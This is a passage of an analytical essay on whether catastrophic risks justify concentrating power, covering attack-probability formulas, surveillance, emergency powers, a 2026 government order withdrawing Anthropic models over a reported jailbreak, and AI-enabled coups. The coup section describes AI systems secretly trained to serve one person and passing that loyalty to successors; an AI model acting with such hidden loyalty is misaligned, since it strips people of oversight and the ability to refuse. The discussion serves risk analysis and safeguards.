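The third premise rests on large numbers. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a simple formula. If E people or groups can each end civilisation, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year, the chance that civilisation survives y years is

(1 − P)^(E·y)

Suppose a million people have the capability and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that none of them uses it that year is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one attack is therefore about 63 per cent in one year and above 99.99 per cent over ten years.

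If the police stop 99 per cent of attempts, the chance of a successful attack falls to about 1 per cent a year, but the risk accumulates to about 10 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a hundred. To keep the risk over a century at 1 per cent, the police would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of attempts.

The number of capable people (E), their yearly chance of attacking (P) and the success rate of the police are all guesses. The formula also assumes that people act independently, that nothing changes over time and that every successful attack destroys civilisation. Nobody has measured P. As a rough stand-in for E, Sotos counted author names on scientific articles about genetic techniques and found about 180,000 that appeared on five or more articles over eight years. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms.

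*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) shows how much the risk depends on the price of an attack. The table keeps the guess of one in a million per year and varies only the number of people or families who could afford an attack.

| Who could attack | Number | Chance of an attack in one year | Time until an attack is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million people | 1,000,000 | 63% | 8 months |
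| Authors of five or more articles on genetic techniques | 180,000 | 16% | 4 years |
| Anyone with 1 billion dollars | 2,755 | 0.3% | 250 years |
| Anyone with 10 billion dollars | 228 | 0.02% | 3,000 years |

The case for drastic measures therefore depends heavily on the second premise. A technology that only billionaires could afford would still be dangerous, but people would have much longer to find a defence.

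Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. That is a share of the population, whereas P is a yearly chance that applies equally to everyone. With a million capable people chosen at random, the chance that at least one belongs to a one-in-a-million group is again 63 per cent. But if none does, next year is no more dangerous than this one, unless people change or new ones acquire the skill. If the risk takes this form, careful checks on people entering the field would achieve much of what constant surveillance would.

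There is some evidence that such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. P also includes accidents. Sotos mentions an influenza virus that caused a worldwide pandemic in the late 1970s after a laboratory had preserved it.

Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule creates many of the people who want devastation, by teaching contempt for life or by driving its victims to despair. If so, surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father, so this remains a hypothesis. Under the formula, surveillance that stopped half of all attempts would achieve nothing if it doubled the number of people who wanted to attack. If it stopped 99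 per cent, it would have to increase their number a hundredfold to cancel out the benefit.

### Defence after the attack

A technology is offence-dominant when attacking with it takes far fewer resources than defending against the attack. People then cannot rely on the defenders' greater numbers and wealth to protect them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that biology and critical infrastructure are both offence-dominant. Developing a cure takes longer than making and releasing a pathogen, and the pathogen multiplies in the meantime. The same report notes that the United States spent heavily during the Cold War on a shield against nuclear missiles but never built an impermeable one.

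Sotos explains why a late defence against disease is difficult. People must detect the attack, identify the pathogen, and then develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a remedy before the disease takes hold. If each of these seven steps independently had a 90 per cent chance of finishing in time, the chance of all seven doing so would be only 48 per cent. Having better AI than the attacker might not solve this problem. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to develop.

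The evidence from computing is more mixed. In a 2019 analysis summarised in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that extra investment on both sides tends to help the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the two sides search for them independently. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have about 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, that number rises to 25. It falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and to zero once the defender has found all 100.

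More spending does not always help the defender, though. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who can also degrade the defences they face. The more a defender has deployed, the more an attacker gains by degrading it, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose that advantage as spending grows. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) casts doubt on whether a single offence-defence balance can be usefully defined even for cyber conflict, because the term can refer to the likelihood of attack, the damage or the difficulty. In biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence now has the advantage and that AI may increase it, but it also describes many questions about the balance as open.

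The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a fast-spreading engineered disease, but it doesn't hold for every technology. It also covers only defence that starts after the attack. Vaccines and clean indoor air could protect people beforehand, and in Sotos's formula such defences lower E, because fewer people can then mount an attack that works. Bostrom also says that a vulnerability closes once people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage.

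### Screening and false accusations

Suppose an authority screens the same million capable people every year, and its system flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. It will accuse about 1,000 innocent people a year. If one attacker is expected among the million, that is about 1,000 false accusations for each attacker, even if the system never misses one. If the authority cannot tell who is capable and has to screen all 8 billion people on Earth, the same error rate produces 8 million false accusations.

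The 0.1 per cent is another guess, and the share of attackers that a system catches would be even harder to establish. Engineers can estimate the rate of false alarms by trying the system on ordinary people, but they cannot learn from experience whether it catches 99 per cent of people trying to destroy civilisation, because there have been too few of them.

Bostrom suggests that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent would have a ratio ten times worse. The same error rate would be much easier to bear under a milder policy Bostrom mentions, which would merely keep suspects away from the necessary equipment.

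If one attack would kill a billion people, many would accept 1,000 wrongful arrests to stop it. Hanson distrusts such reasoning. He cites the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law" and points out that extreme but unlikely scenarios exist on both sides. Anyone who counts a small chance of an engineered plague must also count a small chance of permanent tyranny. He also objects that Bostrom looks for new advantages of stronger governance but not for new disadvantages. Bostrom could fairly reply that he openly leaves the disadvantages out and that a partial analysis can still be useful, but then his paper cannot by itself show that surveillance would make people safer overall.

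### Whether only a central authority can prevent an attack

Bostrom himself lists measures that fall far short of watching everyone. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Employers could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms, and governments could license amateur biologists. National governments can do much of this separately, but an attacker can go to the country with the laxest rules, so the measures work best under a common minimum standard. An international body that could enforce such a standard everywhere would be a central authority for that one matter, but not a world government.

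States have sometimes managed to agree without such a body. The Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and Bostrom partly credits treaties with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. But the two superpowers feared nuclear war for decades, and their arsenals still grew to about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Agreement came more easily when states had little to gain by cheating.

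Vitalik Buterin rejects the fifth premise altogether in his d/acc programme, which aims for defences that anyone can use without a central controller. The premise is too strong for most threats. It is most convincing for the extreme kind of Type 1 threat, in which the materials are everywhere, no protection exists and a single successful attack is fatal. Every territory would then need effective policing, and somebody would have to deal with any state that refused to provide it.

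Nielsen accepts that the history of the East German secret police and similar organisations gives good reason to fear surveillance, but he wonders whether a better system is possible. He is struck by how little harm companies such as Apple and Google seem to have done to individuals, given how much the companies know about them. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while giving strong guarantees of freedom and privacy, but he does not offer a design. He expects plenty of room for improvement because most existing surveillance has developed with little outside oversight or competition.

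Once a black ball appears, it may be too late to start building a surveillance system. The kind Bostrom describes would take years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might be used within days or even hours. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on.

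## The argument from speed

A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour. In 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. No parliament can meet, debate and vote that quickly. The argument from speed concludes that a few people must be able to decide for everyone:

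1. Some threats can do fatal damage within hours or minutes.
2. A large assembly, or a council of many communities, cannot decide in that time.
3. One person or a very small group can.
4. Their quick decision, even with extra mistakes, is better than a late one.
5. So a few people must hold the power to decide for everyone.

Nobody seriously doubts that some threats are this fast, or that one person can decide sooner than five hundred. The dispute is about how many extra mistakes the speed causes, and whether deciding quickly requires power that nobody else can check.

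### Hamilton's single executive

Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70* (1788), defended the plan to give the United States a single president who did not need a council's consent. He argued that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more easily to one man than to a group, and diminish as the group grows. He thought two leaders of equal rank would quarrel out of pride as well as honest disagreement. In an emergency, their quarrel could paralyse the government or split the country into factions.

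Hamilton wanted speed in the executive but not in the legislature. In a legislature, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because party quarrels encourage careful thought and restrain the majority. Once a law has passed, further disagreement only gets in the way of carrying it out. His reasoning therefore leaves two of the five tasks of defence, setting rules and paying, to a slow assembly, and gives one man the urgent decisions and the command of those who act on them.

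Hamilton also thought a single executive was safer than a shared one. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor and the council blamed each other, and the public could not tell who was responsible. A single executive could not shift the blame in this way. Hamilton thought a small group was no safer than one man, because its members could easily conspire. He considered the ten decemvirs who usurped power in early Rome more dangerous together than any one of them would have been alone.

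Hamilton wanted the president to depend on the people and answer to them, so he was arguing for a central authority without concentrated power. His argument is weak on secrecy, which he counts among the advantages of a single executive, because people cannot watch a president closely if he may hide what he is doing.

### The Roman dictatorship

Hamilton cited Rome as a precedent. He wrote that it often had to take refuge in "the absolute power of a single man", appointing dictators against ambitious citizens and rebellions as well as invaders.

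A consul usually named the dictator, at the senate's request, for a particular task, and the dictator had to step down within six months. The Romans used the office dozens of times over about three centuries, and none of those dictators made himself a permanent ruler. They then let it lapse for more than a hundred years. In 82 BC Sulla, whose army had just captured the city, took the title without any time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both men already controlled Rome by force, and the office made their rule look lawful. The early limits had worked while dictators lacked armies that would follow them against the state.

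Rome's war against Hannibal supports Hamilton's case for a single commander, but not because a single commander acts faster. After a crushing defeat in 217 BC, the Romans made Fabius Maximus dictator, and he used his authority to avoid battle and wear the enemy down. The next year two consuls led the army. The historian Polybius writes that they commanded on alternate days and disagreed about whether to fight, and that the bolder one led the army out on his day. The Romans were crushed at Cannae and lost perhaps 50,000 men. Polybius was close to the other consul's family, so he may have been unfair about who was to blame. If his account is right, the divided command was quicker to fight than Fabius had been, and it fought too soon.

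### Sole authority over nuclear weapons

The president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons without the consent of Congress, the cabinet or the generals. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that there is no time to ask them. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about fifteen minutes, and officers would need part of that time to check the warning and brief the president. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

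Presidential control of nuclear weapons began for a reason other than speed. In August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his express approval. This took the decision away from the military and made the weapons harder to use.

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, objects to the whole arrangement. She argues that the American Constitution deliberately made war difficult to start by requiring many people to agree to it first. Congress has to declare war, and a large part of the population has to be willing to fight. Nuclear weapons remove both obstacles, because one person can kill millions without anybody's consent. Scarry concludes that a country with such weapons is a monarchy in the matter that counts most, whatever its constitution says, and that it must get rid of them to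 govern itself.

A defender of sole authority can reply that a country which needed a vote before it could retaliate might tempt an enemy to strike first, and that giving up its own weapons would not remove the enemy's. This is a serious reply, but it does not justify sole authority in every case. Missiles hidden in submarines would survive a first strike, so the president could retaliate hours or days later. The president would need to decide within minutes mainly to fire land-based missiles before the enemy destroyed them. The president can also order the first use of nuclear weapons, when no enemy missile is in the air, and speed is then usually no reason to bypass Congress.

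A false alarm in 1983 showed how dangerous haste can be. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. Ground radar found nothing, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. The case does not clearly favour group decisions either, since a committee might have trusted the warning.

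When real attacks are very rare, nearly all alarms are false. This is also why so many innocent people are accused in mass screening. A leader who responds immediately to every alarm will almost certainly start a war by mistake.

### Other ways to be fast

The river towns described in the first section could wait until a flood is coming and then let one official decide whether to open the floodgate. They could also meet in a dry summer and agree that the gate opens when the upstream gauge reads eight metres, and that the city compensates the valley's farmers. The gate would then open just as quickly, and the valley would have had a say. Similarly, Scarry argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people who have practised resuscitation can act at once because they did the thinking beforehand.

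Governments have applied this idea even to nuclear weapons. Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower delegated to some American commanders the authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Outside defence, American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for fifteen minutes when a leading share index falls 7 per cent in a day, without a vote on whether there is a crisis.

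All these methods are fast, but they have different faults. A rule can fail in a situation its authors did not foresee, which is why Hamilton refused to limit the powers of defence. Delegation lets more people make a fatal mistake. If three commanders can each launch alone, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that an attack has begun, the chance that at least one of them launches is 27 per cent. An automatic trigger acts on its sensors' mistakes. A machine that launched missiles whenever the satellites reported five incoming ones would have started a nuclear war in 1983.

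A fast response to foreseeable dangers, then, does not require one person with wide discretion. Somebody has to improvise when a danger is unforeseen, and Hamilton is right that a small number of people can do it fastest. But a person who can act within an hour may still have to explain the decision to a court or legislature the next week, and may lose office over it.

### What an hour of delay is worth

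A simple calculation shows when speed is worth the extra mistakes. Suppose that one person needs 1 hour to decide and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Three such people who vote need 6 hours. A majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8 per cent

If a wrong action does 100 units of harm, a single person's mistakes do 10 units on average and the panel's do 2.8. The panel therefore prevents 7.2 units of harm but takes five hours longer, so it is better only if each hour of delay does less than 1.44 units of harm (7.2/5).

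A larger panel makes fewer mistakes still, but each extra member helps less. If five people take 12 hours, the best choice depends on the cost of delay as follows:

| Who decides | Time taken | Chance of a wrong decision | Best when an hour of delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 hour | 10% | more than 1.44 |
| Majority of three | 6 hours | 2.8% | between 0.32 and 1.44 |
| Majority of five | 12 hours | 0.9% | less than 0.32 |

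These limits rise in proportion to the harm a mistake does. If a wrong action does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the panel of three does better than the single person as long as an hour of delay does less than 14.4 units. So a catastrophic threat does not by itself favour a quick decision, because the wrong response may be catastrophic too.

The result depends on the three people making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty satellite data, they may all make the same mistake, in which case the panel is still wrong 10 per cent of the time and only adds delay. If they share the same mistake in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, the panel is wrong 6.4 per cent of the time, and the limit falls from 1.44 to 0.72. Three advisers chosen by the same leader, with the same briefing and the same fear of contradicting him, may be little better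 than one.

Hamilton's worry about shared responsibility also applies here. If each panel member takes less care because the others will share the blame, and is therefore wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. The panel would then be slower and slightly less accurate than the single person.

The calculation also assumes that every hour of delay is equally harmful. With an incoming missile, delay does little harm until the missile lands, after which a decision may be too late. A panel that needs six hours to decide is useless when the deadline is fifteen minutes, unless its members agreed on a rule in advance or the country can safely do nothing for the moment.

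### Emergency powers in natural disasters

About nine in ten national constitutions let the government declare a state of emergency, which usually shifts power to the executive and lets it suspend some rights. If the argument from speed is right, governments with stronger emergency powers should save more lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, tested this with natural disasters in 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. They used up to 1,511 observations, each covering one country in a year when it had at least one substantial disaster.

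They measured emergency powers with a six-part index they introduced in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2016). Three parts measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who has to agree, and which events justify it. The other three measure whether the executive gains the power to dissolve parliament, to suspend basic rights, and to seize property or censor the media. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means fewer limits on the executive.

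Bjørnskov and Voigt then compared the number of people killed, allowing for how many people the disasters affected and for differences in income, population, region and form of government. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this difference. How easy it was to declare an emergency made no clear difference overall, although in earthquakes and floods more people died where it was easy.

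The results by type of government are more favourable to Hamilton. Presidential democracies lost fewer lives than parliamentary ones, as he would have expected of a single executive. Autocracies were worse at protecting freedoms such as speech and movement after a disaster. Royal dictatorships also seemed to save fewer lives, but Bjørnskov and Voigt attribute this to a few oil-rich monarchies and do not think it is a real effect. Together, the results give some support to a single executive with limited emergency powers, although this conclusion combines two separate estimates.

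Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. After a hurricane hit the Dominican Republic, for example, the dictator Rafael Trujillo declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and tightened a hold on the country that lasted for decades. If leaders were abusing their emergency powers, however, the extra deaths should occur mainly in countries that had declared an emergency, and Bjørnskov and Voigt found no significant difference between those countries and the others. Their estimates on this point are too imprecise to rule the explanation out.

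Another possibility is that bad governments write permissive constitutions. A regime that wants the right to dissolve parliament may also neglect building codes and hospitals, and that neglect could cause the deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked that countries with more disasters do not have more permissive constitutions, and they allowed for the previous year's deaths, but generally bad government could still explain the result. A better test would follow the same countries before and after they changed their emergency rules. Censorship could bias the result the other way, since a government that can silence the press can also hide deaths, which would make strong powers look less harmful than they are.

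Floods also differ from enemies in that they cannot exploit openness or delay, so secrecy is useless against them and quick orders from the top may add little. Neighbours with boats do much of the rescue work, and they need accurate news and freedom to move. An invader or a hacker, by contrast, can follow public debates, avoid the defenders and attack while parliament is voting. The study is therefore good evidence against giving governments sweeping powers over natural disasters, but much weaker evidence about war. Bjørnskov and Voigt themselves treat terrorism and domestic turmoil in separate chapters of their book *State of Emergency* (2024).

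But the danger of abuse is probably greater when the threat is human. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Some governments had no right to declare the emergency, others broke the constitution while it lasted, and others kept it going too long. Unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocrats than in democracies. Among emergencies declared over domestic events, unlawful ones were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. This does not support the idea that generous powers will keep leaders within the law.

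The 13 per cent leaves out lawful abuses, such as closing newspapers where the constitution allows it. It also counts technical breaches, which may do little harm, so it could either understate or overstate abuse.

### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

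According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter did not explain the danger in detail. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown the government a jailbreak (a way round Fable's safeguards), which Sacks described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and, by his account, used export controls only after the company refused.

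Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit one. If so, the order removed little of the danger, because those other models stayed available. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the technique in Amazon's report. Fable's underlying model was more capable than its competitors, so a broader jailbreak would have been much more dangerous. The government could reasonably worry that somebody would find one.

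Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in dealing with the risks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

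The order took effect within hours, but lifting it took eighteen days. Speed is easier to justify for an order like this than for a missile launch, because the government can later restore the model. If a mistaken action does little harm and can be reversed, it can make sense to act first and investigate afterwards. Acting first then requires a quick review by someone other than the official who gave the order, which the export rules did not guarantee. It is also doubtful that hours mattered in this case, since by Sacks's account the government had time to negotiate with Anthropic first.

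Officials acted quickly by using a power that Congress designed for other purposes. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has often done so to stop sales of chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a few listed countries, yet barred foreigners of every nationality. It also doubts that answering a user's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but wants Congress to set standards and a procedure.

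Many critics say the government now licenses AI models without a law that allows it to. On 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic made the programme compulsory. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it more widely. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded in June that the programme had become compulsory.

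The Center for American Progress accepts that the danger may have justified the action against Anthropic, and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. But it objects that nobody outside the administration can check how the president uses that power. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military use of the company's models, so an outsider cannot easily tell a security decision from a reprisal. The think tank also warns that an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a new model before an election. It wants any restriction to be public, open to challenge in court and reversible by Congress. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

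*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable to the June executive order. It argues that the order laid the groundwork for a government benchmark that could show when a model becomes dangerous. Like the gauge on the river, such a benchmark could let everyone know in advance what reading would trigger action.

That would require the government to publish the rule. The administration reportedly completed its framework for the most capable models in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

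## What concentrated power puts at risk

Soldiers, surveillance and emergency funds can protect a society from catastrophe, but the people who control them can use them against that society. If nobody else can check or remove those people, four harms become more likely: deliberate abuse, entrenchment after the emergency ends, mistakes that nobody can correct, and a loss of variety in how people live. The four have different causes, so a safeguard against one may not prevent the others. A kind and honest ruler, for example, could still make a disastrous mistake.

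### Four harms

Rulers can deliberately abuse their power by doing things most of their subjects would never accept. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours career guide, gives two causes of such abuse: people willing to seize power probably tend to have other bad traits, and even rulers who start with good intentions lose an important reason to serve others once their position is secure.

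Emergency powers can become entrenched even when the emergency is real and the government is honest. The officials who would have to give up the powers benefit from them, and after a few years they may also fear prosecution for how they used them. Syria's government declared a state of emergency in 1963 and did not lift it until 2011.

Mistakes last longer under concentrated power because frightened subordinates hide bad news, and nobody else has the authority to change course. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government moved Chinese peasants into huge communes and demanded impossible harvests. Local officials reported the harvests Mao wanted, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Hadshar also worries about moral mistakes, and asks readers to imagine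 that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

When one authority sets the same rules for everybody, there is less variety, and people who dislike the rules have nowhere else to go. Writing for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin objects that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government. They would also lose the chance to see how other policies work elsewhere. But small communities can oppress people too, so variety helps people much more if they are free to leave. Several American states, for example, enforced racial segregation until federal courts and Congress stopped them.

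These harms matter to the dispute over central defence because a central government's mistakes can reach everybody. Suppose every government has a 10 per cent chance of adopting a disastrous policy. If one government rules everybody, there is a 10 per cent chance that everybody suffers. If ten governments rule equal populations and decide independently, the average share of people who suffer is still 10 per cent, but the chance that everybody suffers is one in ten billion. The countries that escape can send help, take in refugees and show what works better.

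The result reverses if one government's mistake is enough to kill everybody, as a leak of the worst kind of engineered disease might. The chance that at least one of the ten governments makes such a mistake is 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single government. Separate governments are therefore safer when a mistake stays local, but a single government may be safer when the mistake spreads.

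### A tyranny without rivals

Entrenchment is the most serious of the four harms because it makes the others permanent. Most totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives, have not lasted long. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and drove out the Khmer Rouge. The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died in 1953, as did China after Mao died in 1976.

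The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), considers whether a future regime could last much longer. He had already outlined his argument in a post on Econlib (2005):

1. To last, a totalitarian regime needs successors who still believe in it.
2. As long as freer countries exist, the regime must keep up with them or fall dangerously behind.
3. To keep up, it has to expose its future leaders to the outside world, which weakens their belief.
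4. A world government would have no rivals, so a totalitarian one could keep its future leaders away from such influences.

Caplan concluded that the great political danger was "movement in the direction of world government", and the great technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession. In a passage he later quoted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more. The chapter also gives estimates of 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admitted that the figures involved a lot of guesswork, and warned that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring about a worse one.

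North Korea is a difficult case for Caplan. The Kim family has passed power down twice, although South Korea next door is far richer and freer. Foreign countries have also helped the regime survive. China's army saved it in 1950, and hostility from abroad gives it an excuse for repression. Rivals therefore do not always bring a tyranny down, but Caplan's argument requires only that they make its fall more likely. The Soviet and Chinese cases support that claim, although there have been too few totalitarian regimes to measure the effect.

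His argument applies to a world government with authority over every matter. An international body that could only inspect laboratories would leave countries in place as rivals and examples to one another.

### People who can refuse

Rulers have always depended on other people. David Hume wrote in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". Even a despot who drove his subjects like animals had to persuade his own guards to follow him.

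In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers began a general strike. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was resisting a coup, and the coup collapsed.

An officer's refusal to obey does not always prevent violence. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, but the government replaced him and other units opened fire.

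Suppose a plot fails if any participant refuses or exposes it, and each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has about one chance in 23,000 of succeeding, while one that needs ten has a 90 per cent chance. Real people don't act independently, because they watch what others do before choosing a side. This can help a coup. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it. But a plotter who needs fewer people still has fewer chances of being betrayed.

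### How AI could take their place

Advanced AI could remove this limit by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. Leaders with plans on that scale have to convince many people that the plans are good, or at least acceptable, but with enough capable AI systems they would have to convince far fewer.

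Some people would have better AI systems than others. AI companies already use some models they have not released to the public. If AI also speeds up AI research, the leading developer's models could improve faster than its rivals', and a few people could end up with far more skilled labour than everyone else.

They would still have to turn that advantage into political power, and a coup is the most direct way. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar identify three conditions that would make one easier:

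- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody inside an AI company could train a system to serve him while it appeared to work normally. If that system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the best systems for planning, weapons design or hacking to itself. With a large enough lead in hacking, it could disable or take over many military systems at once.

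Wealth is a slower route to concentrated power. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and content, because healthy, content people work, pay taxes and seldom rebel. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have more reason to please those companies than to please voters. In an extreme case, one company or country could outgrow all the others. A company that produced 1 per cent of world output and doubled in size each year relative to everyone else would produce half of world output in less than seven years and 99 per cent in a little over 13. No company has kept up such growth for that long, and Hadshar calls this route speculative.

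Most people would have good reason to resist, but they would have to notice the danger and act together. Companies and governments could keep their most capable systems secret, and events might move too fast for people to follow. Many people would also depend on AI advisers, which could be biased in favour of the companies that made them.

Once a regime no longer needed human workers or soldiers, strikes would do it little harm and uprisings would have little chance against automated forces. AI could also solve the succession problem that Caplan describes, because AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's aims indefinitely after his death.

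Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for worrying about one rests on reasoning about each step. Hadshar acknowledges several reasons a coup might fail or never be attempted. AI might not become capable enough, or competition might keep similar systems in many hands. People who are powerful today would fight to keep their position, and a plotter might fear that the AI would turn on him. The military step also looks hard, because armed forces would have to give one person's systems control of enough force to win.

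One possible safeguard is to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious soldier would. A well-made system might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But copies of one model, unlike individual soldiers, would tend to make the same decision, so if somebody had secretly altered the model, every copy might obey that person. Hadshar therefore also proposes audits for secret loyalties, and access for legislators and auditors to the most capable systems. She warns that closer government control of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

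### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts how dangerous this kind of concentration is compared with other risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then may change their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

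Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above 100 billion dollars, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical and cost-effective ones.

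| | Power centralisation | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without new measures | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 12.1–24.8% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe with practical measures | 11% | 12% |
| Experts who put it among their three greatest concerns | 23.5% | 26.8% |

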